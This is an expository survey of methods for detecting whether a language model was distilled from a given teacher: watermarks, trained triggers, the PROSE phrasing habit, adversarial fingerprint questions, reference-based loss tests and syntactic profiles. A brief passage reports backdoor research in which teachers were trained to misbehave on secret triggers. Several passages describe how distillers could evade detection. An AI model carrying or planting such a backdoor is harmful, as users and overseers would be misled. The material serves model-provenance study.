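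A tester with the weights could still identify most of these students. With a window of three and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, an open-weight test flagged 73 percent of the students fine-tuned on other subjects and 97 percent of those fine-tuned on multilingual maths. *Watermark Basins* presents this as a sign that the basin survives in the weights. But the tester had to feed each student the solutions it had been trained on, which the teacher's owner might not be able to identify. On new prompts, detection fell by 41 to 87 percentage points. An appendix to the paper therefore gives a narrower interpretation, that the students still have their training solutions memorized. The 2024 retraining experiment is better evidence that the watermark itself can survive, because it reached a p-value of 10^−8 on watermarked text that the student had never seen.

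## Controlled experiments: secret test questions put to the suspect

A watermark test needs thousands of ordinary answers because each one carries only a faint trace. An owner can instead prepare a few questions to which only the teacher and its descendants should give a particular answer. The owner can either train the teacher to give that answer to a secret input, called a trigger, or compute questions that exploit the teacher's existing quirks without changing it. Researchers designed most of these tests to find copied models without comparing weights, and few have tried them on distilled students.

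### Triggers trained into the teacher

*The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) re-created several trigger methods to compare with its own. Instructional Fingerprinting trains the teacher to answer eight meaningless strings with one fixed response. The owner later sends these strings to the suspect and looks for that response. Chain & Hash uses ten readable questions, and a hash function picks the answer to each from a list of 256. Two correct answers identify the model. A suspect picking from the list at random would get two or more right only about 7 times in 10,000.

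A trigger can therefore provide strong evidence from a few queries. However, *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (2026) points out that odd question-and-answer pairs are easy to notice, and that a test requiring an exact match can fail if the suspect's operator changes how the model runs.

### Why students don't learn the trigger

A student's training loss is computed only on text that the teacher generated for the distiller. If the distiller never sends the trigger, the teacher never generates the secret answer, so the loss does not make the student more likely to give it.

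Owners try to keep the secret answer away from ordinary customers, and the better they succeed, the less of the fingerprint a distiller collects. For example, in the Sun version of Instructional Fingerprinting, 8 of the 128 training examples contained a trigger, 8 were near misses that the teacher had to answer normally, and 112 were ordinary instructions.

*Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) measured the effect with backdoors, which use triggers for sabotage. Teachers misbehaved on about 20 percent of prompts containing the trigger, while students trained on the teachers' answers to clean prompts misbehaved on less than 6 percent of them.

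*Inherited or Learned?* (2026) cites two earlier studies with the same result for simple, rare triggers. One of them avoided the problem by building a trigger from several tokens that are common in distillation data, so the student sees the tokens but never the whole trigger. But a student can learn the secret response only if some of it appears in answers to ordinary prompts, where customers may see it too. Ma and colleagues accept this exposure in their trace rewriting method, which puts the trigger and its target into a tenth of the teacher's answers.

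### PROSE, a habit of phrasing

Sun and colleagues propose PROSE, a method that makes the teacher end nearly every answer on one subject with a sentence of the same underlying structure. "After combining the amounts, the result comes to 42" and "The result comes to 42 after the values are added" use different words, but both relate a calculation to a result and the result to a number.

PROSE describes such structures in Abstract Meaning Representation, a notation that represents a sentence as a graph of concepts and the relations between them. Software replaces the specific words and values with categories, so 42 becomes "number". Planting and checking the habit takes four steps.

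1. The owner chooses four private templates for the subject, each an abstract graph.
2. A strong model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, answers maths questions and ends each answer with a sentence that follows an assigned template. Software keeps only the answers whose final sentence is similar enough to the template.
3. The owner fine-tunes the teacher on 500 of these answers and 500 ordinary ones. The ordinary ones keep the habit from spreading to other subjects.
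4. To test a suspect, the owner sends it 100 new maths questions, and an automated judge decides whether each final sentence fits a template.

A Qwen2.5-3B model with the planted habit matched a template in 98 of 100 maths answers and in none of 500 answers to questions from five other benchmarks.

To decide how many matches identify a suspect, Sun and colleagues first tested three unmarked models, none of which produced a match in 100 answers. If the true rate of accidental matches were 2.95 percent, a run of 100 answers without one would happen 5 percent of the time. They take that rate as an upper limit, p₀. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a threshold for M answers and a false-positive rate α:

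M·p₀ + √((M/2)·ln(1/α)).

With M = 100 and α = 0.001, the two terms are 2.95 and 18.58, so the suspect needs at least 22 matches.

### Fifty maths answers were enough

For the distillation test, Sun and colleagues trained each student model on 1,000 examples. They varied the share of maths questions and filled the rest with general instructions.

| Share of maths questions in the training data | Matches in 100 maths answers |
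|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 5% | 57 |
| 10% | 78 |
| 20% | 82 |
| 40% | 89 |
| 60% | 92 |
| 80% | 93 |

At 5 percent, the student had seen 50 maths answers from the teacher, yet it easily passed the threshold. The gradient test for watermarks needed far more marked text. PROSE is probably easier to learn because almost every maths answer shows the whole pattern in the same place.

The main weakness, shown in the first row, is that a student that learns no maths from the teacher shows no trace of the planted habit. The owner must therefore plant the habit in a subject that a rival will want to copy. Huang and colleagues likewise assume that the owner can write test questions relevant to the rival's target task.

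Five earlier fingerprints failed at every share of maths. Four of them depend on triggers, and the students gave none of the secret responses to 8, 10, 95 and 1,024 test inputs respectively. This was predictable, since the training questions contained no triggers.

The fifth method had a better chance because it trains a green-list watermark into the teacher's maths answers, which a student could learn from. Still, no student passed the test, which required a p-value below 0.001; theirs ranged from 0.01 to 0.47. But the watermark was weak even in the teacher, with a p-value of about 10^−7 from 1,000 answers. With the first training data that Sun and colleagues tried, two of their three teachers also failed the test. A stronger watermark might have carried over to the students.

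PROSE has not been tested on a student with a different architecture. Sun and colleagues ran the distillation test only on Qwen2.5-3B. They also planted the habit in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, but tested those models only as modified copies, for example after compression. PROSE could plausibly work across architectures, because any student can in principle learn a habit of phrasing and the judge's only input is text. The table also appears to rest on one student per mixture.

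### When an innocent model has the same habit

The threshold of 22 guards against occasional accidental matches, but not against an innocent model that shares the habit. A model that tends to end its maths solutions with "the result comes to" will do so repeatedly, so 100 of its answers are not 100 independent pieces of evidence. The owner needs to know how common the habit is among innocent models. Three unmarked models are too few to estimate this well, because even if 60 percent of innocent models had the habit, a sample of three would include none of them about one time in sixteen.

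A watermark avoids this difficulty because its key is random and the tester can compare it with decoys. PROSE's templates come from natural sentences that the owner selects, so the owner would have to check them against many public models. The owner would also have to check each subject separately. On medical questions, unmarked models matched a template in 6 to 10 of 100 answers, well above the assumed limit of 2.95 percent. Applying the same formula to the model with the most matches raises the threshold from 22 to 35.

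A distiller may also be able to remove the pattern easily, by deleting the closing sentence of every solution before training and keeping only the working and the final number. Sun and colleagues did not test this. They did translate the marked models' maths answers into French and back, and 79 to 90 percent still matched.

The habit did no visible harm to the teacher. Qwen2.5-3B's average score on six benchmarks rose by 4.9 points, and its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56 to 65 percent. But with only 100 questions per benchmark, a nine-point difference could be due to chance, and a loss of a few points could go unnoticed. As with trace rewriting, some of the gain may come from the much stronger model that wrote the marked answers.

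### Questions computed from an unchanged teacher

Tests that leave the teacher unchanged grew out of work on adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* (2019) looked for altered images that were misclassified by both an image classifier and the students trained on its outputs, but not by independently trained classifiers. Students with a different architecture from the teacher's misclassified the images too. So a student can inherit some of its teacher's characteristic mistakes, at least in image classification.

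*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to language models, using only the teacher to construct the questions. The method starts with a multiple-choice question and records the teacher's answer, say B. The target is the answer to which the teacher assigns the lowest probability, say D. A search program looks for 20 tokens that make the teacher answer D when placed before the question. It uses the teacher's gradients to propose replacement tokens and keeps those that lower −log q, where q is the probability the teacher assigns to D.

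The strength of a question depends on the log-odds L = ln(q/(1 − q)), which are positive when the target is more likely than not. The margin Γ is the smaller of two numbers, L with the added tokens and −L without them:

Γ = min(L_after, −L_before).

A margin of 3 means the tokens raise the target's probability from at most 5 percent to at least 95 percent. The search stops once a question reaches the required margin, because the strongest prefixes also start pushing unrelated models towards the target. The owner keeps 20 questions, and a suspect's score is the share of them it answers with the target letter.

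Wu and colleagues prove that related models score higher on average than independent ones if 2Γ > ε_D + ε_I. The term ε_D is an upper bound on how much a related model loses of the teacher's preference for the target, measured in log-odds, and ε_I is an upper bound on how far the added tokens push an independent model towards the target. The owner can estimate both bounds on known models, but not for an unknown suspect. The proof also gives no reason to expect ε_D to be small for a student that never had the teacher's weights.

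The method is very good at finding copies, with an average AUC of 0.986 across four teachers and their fine-tuned, pruned or merged versions. AUC is the chance that a related model scores higher than an independent one, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

### One Llama student of a Mistral teacher

Wu and colleagues also tested a student, Llama-2-7B, from a different model family than its teacher, Mistral-7B-v0.3. The student trained on 2,472 ordinary multiple-choice questions, with the teacher's letter choices as the answers, and never saw the fingerprint questions. Its accuracy on 100 separate questions rose from 53 to 69 percent, and its agreement with the teacher from 49 to 68 percent.

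The table compares the method with three others that leave the teacher unchanged. TRAP computes a suffix that makes the teacher output a chosen string. ProFLingo computes prompts that make the teacher state something false, such as that the sun rises in the north. ZeroPrint, the method from *Reading Between the Lines*, measures how a model's answers shift when the wording of a prompt changes.

| Method | AUC before distillation | AUC after distillation |
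|---|---|---|
| Targeted counterfactual fingerprinting | 0.31 | 0.88 |
| TRAP | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ProFLingo | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| ZeroPrint | 0.56 | 0.25 |

The AUC, which rose from 0.31 to 0.88, ranks a single student against independent models, of which there were eight for the Mistral teacher. It is not the share of questions that the student answered with the target. An AUC of 0.88 is consistent with a student that outscored seven of the eight. By the formula Chen and Du used, if one innocent model in eight scores at least as high as the student, the p-value is 2/9, or 0.22, which is far too weak for an accusation.

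The scores are also coarse. Six of the independent models gave the target answer to between two and four of the 20 questions, so one or two extra target answers could move the student past most of them.

The experiment lacks a control, which makes the result harder to interpret. The test counts any reply without a clear letter as a miss. Llama-2-7B is a base model that wasn't trained to follow instructions, so fine-tuning may have mainly taught it to reply with a single letter, which alone could raise its score. Training the same model on correct answers, or on another teacher's letters, would show how much of the rise came from Mistral.

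Wu and colleagues argue that the fingerprint grows as the student absorbs more of the teacher's behaviour. They cite a second, smaller training run on the same pair of models, in which the AUC rose from 0.31 to 0.88 over 11 checkpoints. But the student at the first checkpoint, with an AUC of 0.31, and the finished student in the main run, with an AUC of 0.88, both agreed with the teacher on 68 percent of ordinary questions. Either something besides overall agreement affects the fingerprint, or the measurements are too noisy to show the relationship. All the evidence for transfer to another model family comes from two training runs on this one pair of models.

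### Tests tried only on copies

*KinGuard* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trains the teacher on more than 300 short texts about two invented families. The tester gives the suspect the first half of a text and measures how closely its continuation matches the original. In fine-tuned copies, this measure separated these texts from others with AUCs from 0.62 to 1.00, compared with 0.55 in an unmarked model. The experiments also cover merged copies and damaged prompts, but not distilled students. Distillation would probably remove this fingerprint as it removes a trigger, since a distiller has no reason to ask about the invented families.

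Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, use ordinary prompts and an unchanged teacher. They compute how probable each word of the suspect's answers is under the teacher and under several reference models, then train a small network to recognise the resulting patterns. The method needs only text from the suspect. With 20 prompts and a false-positive rate of 3 percent, it detected between 54 and 100 percent of related models, depending on the teacher.

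All the related models in that experiment still contained the teacher's weights. Some ran with different instructions or at lower precision, and others had been fine-tuned or merged. Fine-tuning and merging weakened the similarity, so a student that started from different weights may be harder to recognise.

### How easily the suspect's operator can spot the questions

The operator of a closed suspect model can refuse strange questions or send them to another model. Perplexity indicates how strange a question looks. *KinGuard* compares four methods by the perplexity of their questions and reports each Llama 2 model's average accuracy on general benchmarks.

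| Method | Perplexity of the questions | Accuracy of the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| ProFLingo (teacher unchanged) | 11,249 | 55.9% |
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 1,048 | 55.9% |
| Chain & Hash | 86 | 55.8% |
| KinGuard | 15 | 58.8% |

Training a trigger into the teacher thus barely reduced its accuracy. The gain for KinGuard is hard to explain, because the extra training consisted of 300 passes through texts about invented people.

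PROSE and the Yang method use ordinary questions, which an operator can't easily filter out. Targeted counterfactual fingerprinting also leaves the teacher's answers unchanged, but its questions begin with fragments such as "MonterwebElementXpaths". To make the fragments less conspicuous, Wu and colleagues spread them through the question inside phrases such as "note this clue". The revised questions had lower perplexity and still identified copies well, but Wu and colleagues report no separate distillation results for them. Even the original questions can give only a faint signal through a commercial service. Queried that way, the unmodified Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the target answer to only 29 percent of its own fingerprint questions, compared with 0 to 12 percent for three unrelated models.

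## Controlled experiments: tests for teachers that left no mark

If the owner never watermarked the teacher or trained it to show an identifying behaviour, a natural test measures how well the suspect predicts the teacher's writing. A student was trained on that writing, so it should assign it a high probability. But some text is easy for any model to predict. For example, a worked solution to a school maths problem repeats the same numbers and stock phrases, so a capable model can predict most of it without having seen the teacher's answers.

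Rawat and colleagues found that this makes the simple test unreliable. They trained 19 students and, for each one, chose the candidate teacher whose text the student predicted best. The test was right for two students, whereas guessing among the four candidates would be right for about five. A common correction for repetitive text, which adjusts for how compressible the text is, gave the right answer for all seven students of Llama-3.3-70B and for none of the other 12. A score that favours Llama's text regardless of the student would produce the same result.

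Reversing the test to measure how well each teacher predicts the student's text doesn't solve the problem. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) found that Google's Gemma 2 was unusually bad at predicting its own student's film-review summaries. In the Rawat experiments, the reversed test again worked for Llama's students but mostly failed for the other teachers' students.

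The tester therefore needs a baseline for innocence. Its main sources differ in how much the tester has to know about the student.

| Source of the baseline | What the tester needs from the suspect | What the tester must know or guess |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier version of the suspect | Token probabilities | Which older model the suspect grew out of |
| Models that the tester trains | Token probabilities, or the most likely next token | The suspect's starting model, training recipe and training questions |
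| Answers from unrelated models | Text | The subject the suspect learned from the teacher |
| Answers from other possible teachers | Text | A list of candidates that includes the true teacher |

### The gain over an earlier version

Rawat and colleagues use an earlier version of the suspect as the reference model. A model's loss on a text is the average of −log p over the text's tokens, so a lower loss means better prediction. If ℓ_S is the suspect's loss on a candidate teacher's answer and ℓ_R is the reference model's loss on the same answer, the candidate's score is the average over many answers of

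ℓ_R − ℓ_S.

Suppose there are two candidates, with these losses:

| Author of the text | Loss of the earlier version | Loss of the suspect | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Teacher B | 1.40 | 1.10 | 0.30 |

The method identifies B as the teacher. The suspect's loss on B's text is 0.30 lower than the earlier version's, so a typical token of that text is now about 1.35 times as probable. The suspect's loss alone would point to A, but the earlier version already predicted A's text almost as well, so the suspect has learned little about A's writing since then.

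The students started from four models: two sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B. Their teachers were Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-120b. A fourth candidate teacher, Gemma-3-27B, taught none of them. Each student trained for three epochs on about 1,000 of its teacher's answers to questions from one of two collections, and most of the questions were about maths. Rawat and colleagues kept the 19 students that improved on two maths benchmarks and discarded the five that did not.

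The method identified the right teacher for all 19 students, both on questions from the collection that the student had not seen and on programming questions. The p-value for each student was below 10^−70, but this only rules out the possibility that the true teacher came first by luck in a random ranking of the four candidates. It doesn't measure how likely the method is to accuse an innocent developer.

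The trace also appeared early. Rawat and colleagues saved a copy of a Qwen2.5-1.5B student every 16 training examples, and after 32 examples the method ranked the true teacher first for each of the three possible teachers. The student had by then received only one real update, because the learning rate started close to zero and the first 16 examples did not change the model.

The test can be this sensitive because the reference model was the student's exact starting point, so the two differed only by distillation. Successive releases of a commercial model also differ in other ways, such as training on new web text and new human-written examples, so a small shift towards one teacher's style would be harder to interpret.

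But the reference model doesn't have to be the student's exact starting point. For students based on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the older and larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct worked equally well. Versions of these models not yet trained to follow instructions worked when the teacher was Llama, but never identified the teacher correctly when it was gpt-oss-120b. So a tester doesn't need to know the suspect's architecture, but does need an older, related model with similar training.

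A distiller can weaken the evidence by prompting the teacher to change its usual style. Rawat and colleagues did this with Llama-3.3-70B and trained four students on its outputs. The method identified the right teacher for only two of them. When they then showed each candidate teacher a few of the student's own answers, so that it would write in a similar format, the method identified the right teacher for three. The method also depends on the teacher's written reasoning. It failed on publicly released students of DeepSeek-R1 when only the final answers were available.

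### Deciding whether there was a teacher at all

To decide whether any candidate taught the suspect, Rawat and colleagues use the margin between the two highest scores, which is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25 in the example above. The margin should be large if the true teacher is among the candidates and smaller if it is missing. The full test reports distillation only if the margin is significantly above a threshold on both collections of questions and both point to the same teacher.

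The difficulty is choosing the threshold. Rawat and colleagues set it using some of the students, then applied it to each of the others twice, once with the true teacher on the list and once without, so always answering "no" would be right half the time.

When the remaining students came from a starting model not used to set the threshold, the margin was correct in 63 of 76 trials (82.9 percent). The full test detected 13 of the 19 students and made no false detections. When the remaining students came from a teacher not used to set the threshold, the margin was correct in 46 of 76 trials (60.5 percent). In that case, when the true teacher was not on the list, the full test identified a wrong teacher for five of the 19 students.

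An unfamiliar teacher thus caused more trouble than an unfamiliar student. The margin depends mostly on the teacher. Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-120b, which write long passages of reasoning, left strong traces, and the test detected all 12 of their students. Llama-3.3-70B left a faint trace, and the test detected only one of its seven students. A threshold low enough to detect Llama's students is too low for the other students, whose scores can differ widely even among candidate teachers they weren't trained on.

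This is a bigger problem for an outside auditor than for the teacher's owner, who can train its own students and use them to set the threshold. But even the owner would learn little from this experiment about models that were never distilled, because every trial without the true teacher used a student of some other model.

The method needs token probabilities, so it cannot test most closed rival models. One of the six authors works at OpenAI, which partly funded the research and has a commercial interest in tools that detect distillation, but the paper reports the method's failures in detail.

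Rawat and colleagues also tested for the use of non-ASCII characters, which is more frequent in OpenAI's o1 and o3 than in other models. The test uses two versions of o1's answers, the original and a copy with each non-ASCII character replaced by a six-character code. A student of o1 should gain more on the original. The difference in gain was between 0.057 and 0.073 for four students trained on o1's summarised reasoning and answers, and at most 0.037 for nine models that had probably not learned from o1.

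Three of those nine still had a difference significantly above zero, one with a p-value of 5 × 10^−11. A tiny p-value means only that the difference is not exactly zero. To interpret the size of the difference, the tester has to know how large it gets in models not distilled from the teacher.

### Training both kinds of model

Chen and Du use the 50 innocent shadow models described earlier for that comparison. They also train 50 distilled models, which start from the same Llama model but learn from the teacher's reasoning. Each of the 100 models trains on a random half of the 500 test questions.

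For each question i, the tester measures how well every shadow model predicts the teacher's reasoning and fits one bell curve to the distilled models' results and another to the innocent models'. If the suspect's result is g, the evidence from that question is

λ_i = log( density of g under the distilled curve / density of g under the innocent curve ).

Suppose that for one question the distilled models' average log-probability is −0.80, the innocent models' is −0.86, and both curves have a standard deviation of 0.10. A suspect that scores −0.80 has λ = 0.06² / (2 × 0.10²) = 0.18, so its result is only about 1.2 times as likely for a distilled model as for an innocent one, which is almost no evidence of distillation.

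Individual real questions were about as uninformative. When Chen and Du classified models from one question at a time, the AUC was 0.67, and the detection rate was below 9 percent at a false-positive rate of 5 percent. When they added up λ over all 500 questions, the AUC rose to 1.0 and the two groups no longer overlapped.

Pooling helps this much because the typical gap between the groups grows in proportion to the number of questions, while random variation grows only with the square root of that number. An AUC of 0.67 corresponds to a gap of about 0.62 standard deviations. With 500 independent questions, the gap would be about 0.62 × √500, or 14 standard deviations.

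But the questions are not fully independent, since a quirk in a model's training can shift its results on all of them in the same direction. Chen and Du therefore use the rank-based p-value explained earlier, which cannot go below 0.02, instead of converting the sum directly into a probability.

Dataset inference, the 2021 method designed for stolen classifiers, pools weak evidence in the same way. The owner compares the suspect's behaviour on the private training examples with its behaviour on similar examples not used for training. A single example reveals almost nothing, but a consistent difference across many examples suggests that the suspect inherited knowledge of the private data. The unused examples provide the baseline, so the owner needs no innocent models. Chen and Du also call their pooled test dataset inference, but their baseline comes from models instead of examples.

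The perfect score is weak evidence that the test would work on an unknown student, because the tester knew the suspect's starting model, training recipe and training questions. An owner who could not identify the starting model would have to train a new set of shadow models for each plausible candidate, and Chen and Du did not test what happens if the owner guesses the wrong starting model.

The test could also flag a student of a teacher other than Qwen. Chen and Du tried it only on students of Qwen and on innocent models, which had no teacher and learned from reference answers. The innocent models therefore had no practice in writing a language model's style of reasoning. A student of another teacher would have had that practice and might predict Qwen's reasoning better than any of the innocent models.

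Suspect models trained on paraphrases of the teacher's reasoning moved closer to the innocent models. The shift was larger when a Mistral model wrote the paraphrases than when the teacher did. The test still flagged all of these suspects at a threshold of 0.05, using 20 innocent models.

One of the three measures that Chen and Du tried counts how often the suspect's most likely next token matches the teacher's. It doesn't require probabilities, and it separated the groups equally well. The tester must still be able to make the suspect continue the teacher's answer from every position in it, which an ordinary chat service may not allow.

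### Letting the teacher score the suspect's answers

The teacher's owner always has access to the teacher's probabilities, even when a rival hides those of the suspected student. Huang and colleagues use the teacher's probabilities in DistillTrace, a test for models that read both images and text. The suspect answers a set of questions, and the teacher assigns a probability to each answer. Four unrelated models answer the same questions to provide a baseline.

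The teacher's confidence in an answer is the average of log(p / (1 − p)) over the answer's tokens, where p is the probability the teacher assigns to each token. For each question, the tester subtracts the average confidence in the four unrelated answers from the confidence in the suspect's answer, so a question that every model answers in the same predictable way contributes almost nothing. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a standard test for paired data, checks whether the differences tend to be positive.

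Huang and colleagues trained 64 students, one for each combination of four teachers, four datasets and four starting models. Most combinations paired a teacher with a starting model from a different family. With 200 questions, DistillTrace had an AUC of 0.85 and detected 33 percent of the students at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Seven older fingerprinting methods had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.51 on the same students.

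A detection rate of one in three is modest, but the test conditions are closer to a real investigation than Chen and Du's. The tester needs only text from the suspect model and doesn't have to know its architecture or starting model. Huang and colleagues estimate that asking 200 questions through a commercial interface would cost about 57 cents.

The operator of a suspect model can weaken the test without retraining the model. Detection at the same false-positive rate fell to 10 percent when the researchers changed the sampling settings, to 12 percent when they changed the system prompt, and to 19 percent when they added retrieved documents to the questions.

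The Wilcoxon p-value alone would be a poor basis for an accusation. It tests whether the suspect's answers suit the teacher better than the average unrelated model's. Some innocent models will be above that average because they write plainly, and with enough questions even a small lead becomes statistically significant. The detection rate at 1 percent false positives is more informative because it takes into account how innocent models scored.

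### Sentence patterns that students inherit

Word choice depends heavily on the topic, so Wadhwa and colleagues looked at grammar instead. They used software to replace each word with its part of speech, so "the total is large" becomes determiner, noun, verb, adjective. They collected the 50 most common sequences of four parts of speech in the teachers' answers and trained a simple classifier to recognise the teacher from the sequences in a text.

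The students were all versions of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and the five candidate teachers were Llama, Mistral and Gemma models with at least seven billion parameters. The classifier was trained only on the teachers' texts. From the students' texts, it identified the right teacher about 50 to 70 percent of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Measures of overall similarity between student and teacher texts did hardly better than chance.

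Word patterns did nearly as well as grammatical patterns on several datasets and slightly better on general instructions. Grammatical patterns were clearly more accurate on questions that required common sense, at 69 percent against 56. Wadhwa and colleagues say the practical value of these accuracies is unclear.

*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of evidence in a test that can end without naming a teacher. The method, SCOUT, needs only text and has four steps.

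1. The suspect and all candidate teachers answer the same questions, and software counts every sequence of three to five parts of speech.
2. Each candidate's average counts become its profile. SCOUT drops the 15 percent of patterns that vary least between candidates.
3. For each question, SCOUT measures the distance between the suspect's answer and each profile. It also measures how far the other candidates' answers are from that profile.
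4. It subtracts the other candidates' average distance from the suspect's and divides the result by their spread. The candidate with the lowest score wins if its lead over the runner-up exceeds a threshold.

The other candidates serve as examples of models that were not distilled from the teacher being tested. Suppose the suspect's distance is 0.30 from A's profile and 0.35 from B's. The other candidates are on average 0.32 from A, with a spread of 0.05, and 0.50 from B, with a spread of 0.10. The suspect's scores are therefore (0.30 − 0.32)/0.05 = −0.4 for A and (0.35 − 0.50)/0.10 = −1.5 for B. Although the suspect is closer to A, most models write somewhat like A, so its resemblance to B is more unusual.

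Jang and colleagues followed the Rawat design, with the same starting models and teachers. They trained 19 students on maths answers and 19 on conversations, then compared several detection methods on them. The next table shows how many of the 19 students in each group each method detected. It also shows how many students each method matched to a wrong teacher when the true teacher was removed from the list, with a threshold set without the true teacher's students.

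| Method | Maths: detected | Maths: wrong teacher named | Conversation: detected | Conversation: wrong teacher named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over an earlier version | 11 | 10 | 13 | 12 |
| Sentence patterns with a classifier | 14 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| A language model as judge (Solar Pro 4) | 15 | 4 | 15 | 5 |
| SCOUT | 18 | 0 | 15 | 0 |

The reference-based method did worse here than in the Rawat experiments, where it produced a wrong teacher match for five students. The developers of a competing method produced the new figures, but the figures are consistent with the original finding that the reference-based method's threshold transfers poorly to a new teacher. SCOUT did better with less access, using neither token probabilities nor an earlier version of the suspect model.

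Even with no false detections among 19 students, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 14 percent. An owner who wanted to screen 1,000 released models would need to check the rate on far more students.

The result also depends on the list of candidates. With four candidates, only three other models supply the baseline for each profile. When Jang and colleagues added close relatives of the teachers to the list, SCOUT identified the exact teacher much less often, because related models produce similar text. The researchers also found that later fine-tuning on other text can make it impossible to identify the original teacher.

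Some of this evidence is more superficial than the word "syntax" suggests. The software tags punctuation and formatting as well as words. The ten most distinctive patterns of Llama-3.3-70B all came from headings such as "## Step 1", and those of Qwen3-8B from the phrase "let me". Rawat and colleagues found such headings in each of 200 answers by the same Llama model, about seven per answer.

A distiller could remove headings and stock phrases with a short script before training. SCOUT uses many more patterns than these ten, so it might still work on such a student, but Jang and colleagues leave tests against deliberate evasion to future work.

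### Which experts a model uses

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Leave It to the Experts*, look for evidence of distillation inside the model instead. Many large language models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which some layers contain dozens or hundreds of small networks called experts. A router sends each token to only a few of them. Li and colleagues propose that a student picks up some of the way its teacher divides work among its experts.

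They describe the routing in a model's last such layer with two sets of numbers. Specialisation is how often each expert is active on each subject, such as maths or code. Collaboration is how often each pair of experts is active on the same input. Expert 5 in one model need not correspond to expert 5 in another, so they renumber the experts to make the two models as alike as possible. The score is the distance that remains.

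Investigators can't see the routing in most suspect models, and many suspects have no experts at all. For these cases, Li and colleagues train a proxy, a mixture-of-experts model that imitates the suspect's answers, and examine the proxy's routing. They can also train a proxy for the teacher, which in principle extends the method to any architecture.

The teacher was DeepSeek-R1, and its proxy was Moonlight-16B-A3B, trained on the teacher's answers to 280 prompts. The students all started from OLMoE-1B-7B, another mixture-of-experts model. For each of nine datasets, Li and colleagues distilled one student from R1 and trained another without it. The detector had to identify the distilled student in each pair.

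With the students' real routing, the detector was right for eight of the nine pairs. The paper reports this as 94 percent because it averages over four subject groups of unequal size. With proxies for the students as well, the detector was right for all nine. Random guessing would get at least eight of nine right about 2 percent of the time, so the method probably detects something. But a competing method that recognises models by the style of their text was right for seven pairs, so the detector's advantage is only one or two pairs. Prompts designed to make a student reveal its teacher's identity didn't identify the distilled model in any pair.

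The results with proxies on both sides also cast doubt on the explanation. Both proxies began as the same Moonlight model and differed only in the answers they learned to imitate. Any difference in their routing must come from those answers, and the student's internal structure can affect the score only through its text. The proxy may just be an elaborate way of comparing writing styles. That could still be useful when the student's architecture is unknown, but it isn't evidence that routing habits pass from teacher to student.

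The task was also easier than a real case, where a tester can rarely compare the suspect model with an otherwise identical one trained without the teacher. The experiments provided no threshold for judging a suspect model on its own, and all the students had the same architecture.

### Students with a different architecture, in image models

Shi and colleagues varied the architecture more systematically, though with image models. They trained one teacher of each of four architectures on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. They then distilled every teacher into students of all four architectures, using each of three methods. Three-quarters of the 48 students therefore had a different architecture from their teacher.

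The tester in these experiments has the student's weights and can query each candidate teacher, but has none of the training pictures. Random noise is a poor substitute, because networks respond erratically to inputs unlike their training data. Shi and colleagues therefore train a generator to produce pictures that the student classifies confidently. The pictures must also reproduce the averages and variances of internal signals that the student stored during training.

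Each candidate teacher then classifies the same synthetic pictures, and the method picks the one whose outputs best match the student's. Shi and colleagues compared this with baselines that select the random-noise inputs most likely to resemble training data. The accuracies below are averages over tests with different numbers of inputs.

| Task | Candidate teachers | Best baseline | Method of Shi and colleagues |
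|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 52% | 83% |
| ImageNet | 3 | 39% | 67% |
| Generating images from text | 3 | 80% | 96% |

The paper describes these improvements as 59.6, 71.2 and 20.0 percent, which are relative gains. The image generators were ten publicly available students. The tester gives student and teacher an empty prompt and the same random noise, then compares the images. This test needs no synthetic pictures.

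The researchers also tried the yes-or-no question on the image generators, pairing each student with its true teacher and two others. With 50 images per model, a statistical test was right for 86 percent of the 30 pairs, compared with 67 percent for always answering "no". Doubling the number of images lowered accuracy to 80 percent.

The method would need changes to work on language models. Many image networks store the averages that guide the generator, but most language models don't. The image classifiers also learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities, which a rival distilling from text doesn't see.

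Shi and colleagues showed that a student's architecture can mislead a tester. They trained students on a mixture of correct labels and the teacher's outputs, then compared each student with its teacher and with an independent model that had the student's architecture. When the teacher's outputs had less than half the weight in training, the student could resemble the independent model at least as closely as it resembled its teacher. A tester who compared only outputs could then wrongly conclude that the student was distilled from the independent model, and miss the real teacher.

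## Audits of released models

Developers seldom publish a full account of a released model's training data, so a tester usually cannot check a verdict. Rawat and colleagues tried their reference-based test on seven students whose developers did name the teacher. The test compares how well the suspect and an earlier model predict each candidate teacher's text.

All seven students were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek made six of them, starting from Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. Another group trained the seventh, s1.1-32B, on answers generated by R1. R1 routes each token through only part of its network. None of the students does this, so they all differ from R1 in architecture.

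### Students with a known teacher

The ten candidate teachers were R1, three Claude models, OpenAI's o1, o3 and gpt-oss-120b, and one model each from the Gemma, Llama and QwQ families. R1 ranked first for all seven students on both collections of test questions. Rawat and colleagues did not know which prompts the developers had used or how they had filtered the answers, but they knew each student's starting model and used it as the reference. An auditor could not do this for a rival that kept its starting model secret.

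Most of the improvement in accuracy came from comparing each student with its starting model. With that comparison, a much cruder measure, which counts the word sequences that two models share, also picked R1 for every student. Without it, the cruder measure was correct about a third of the time.

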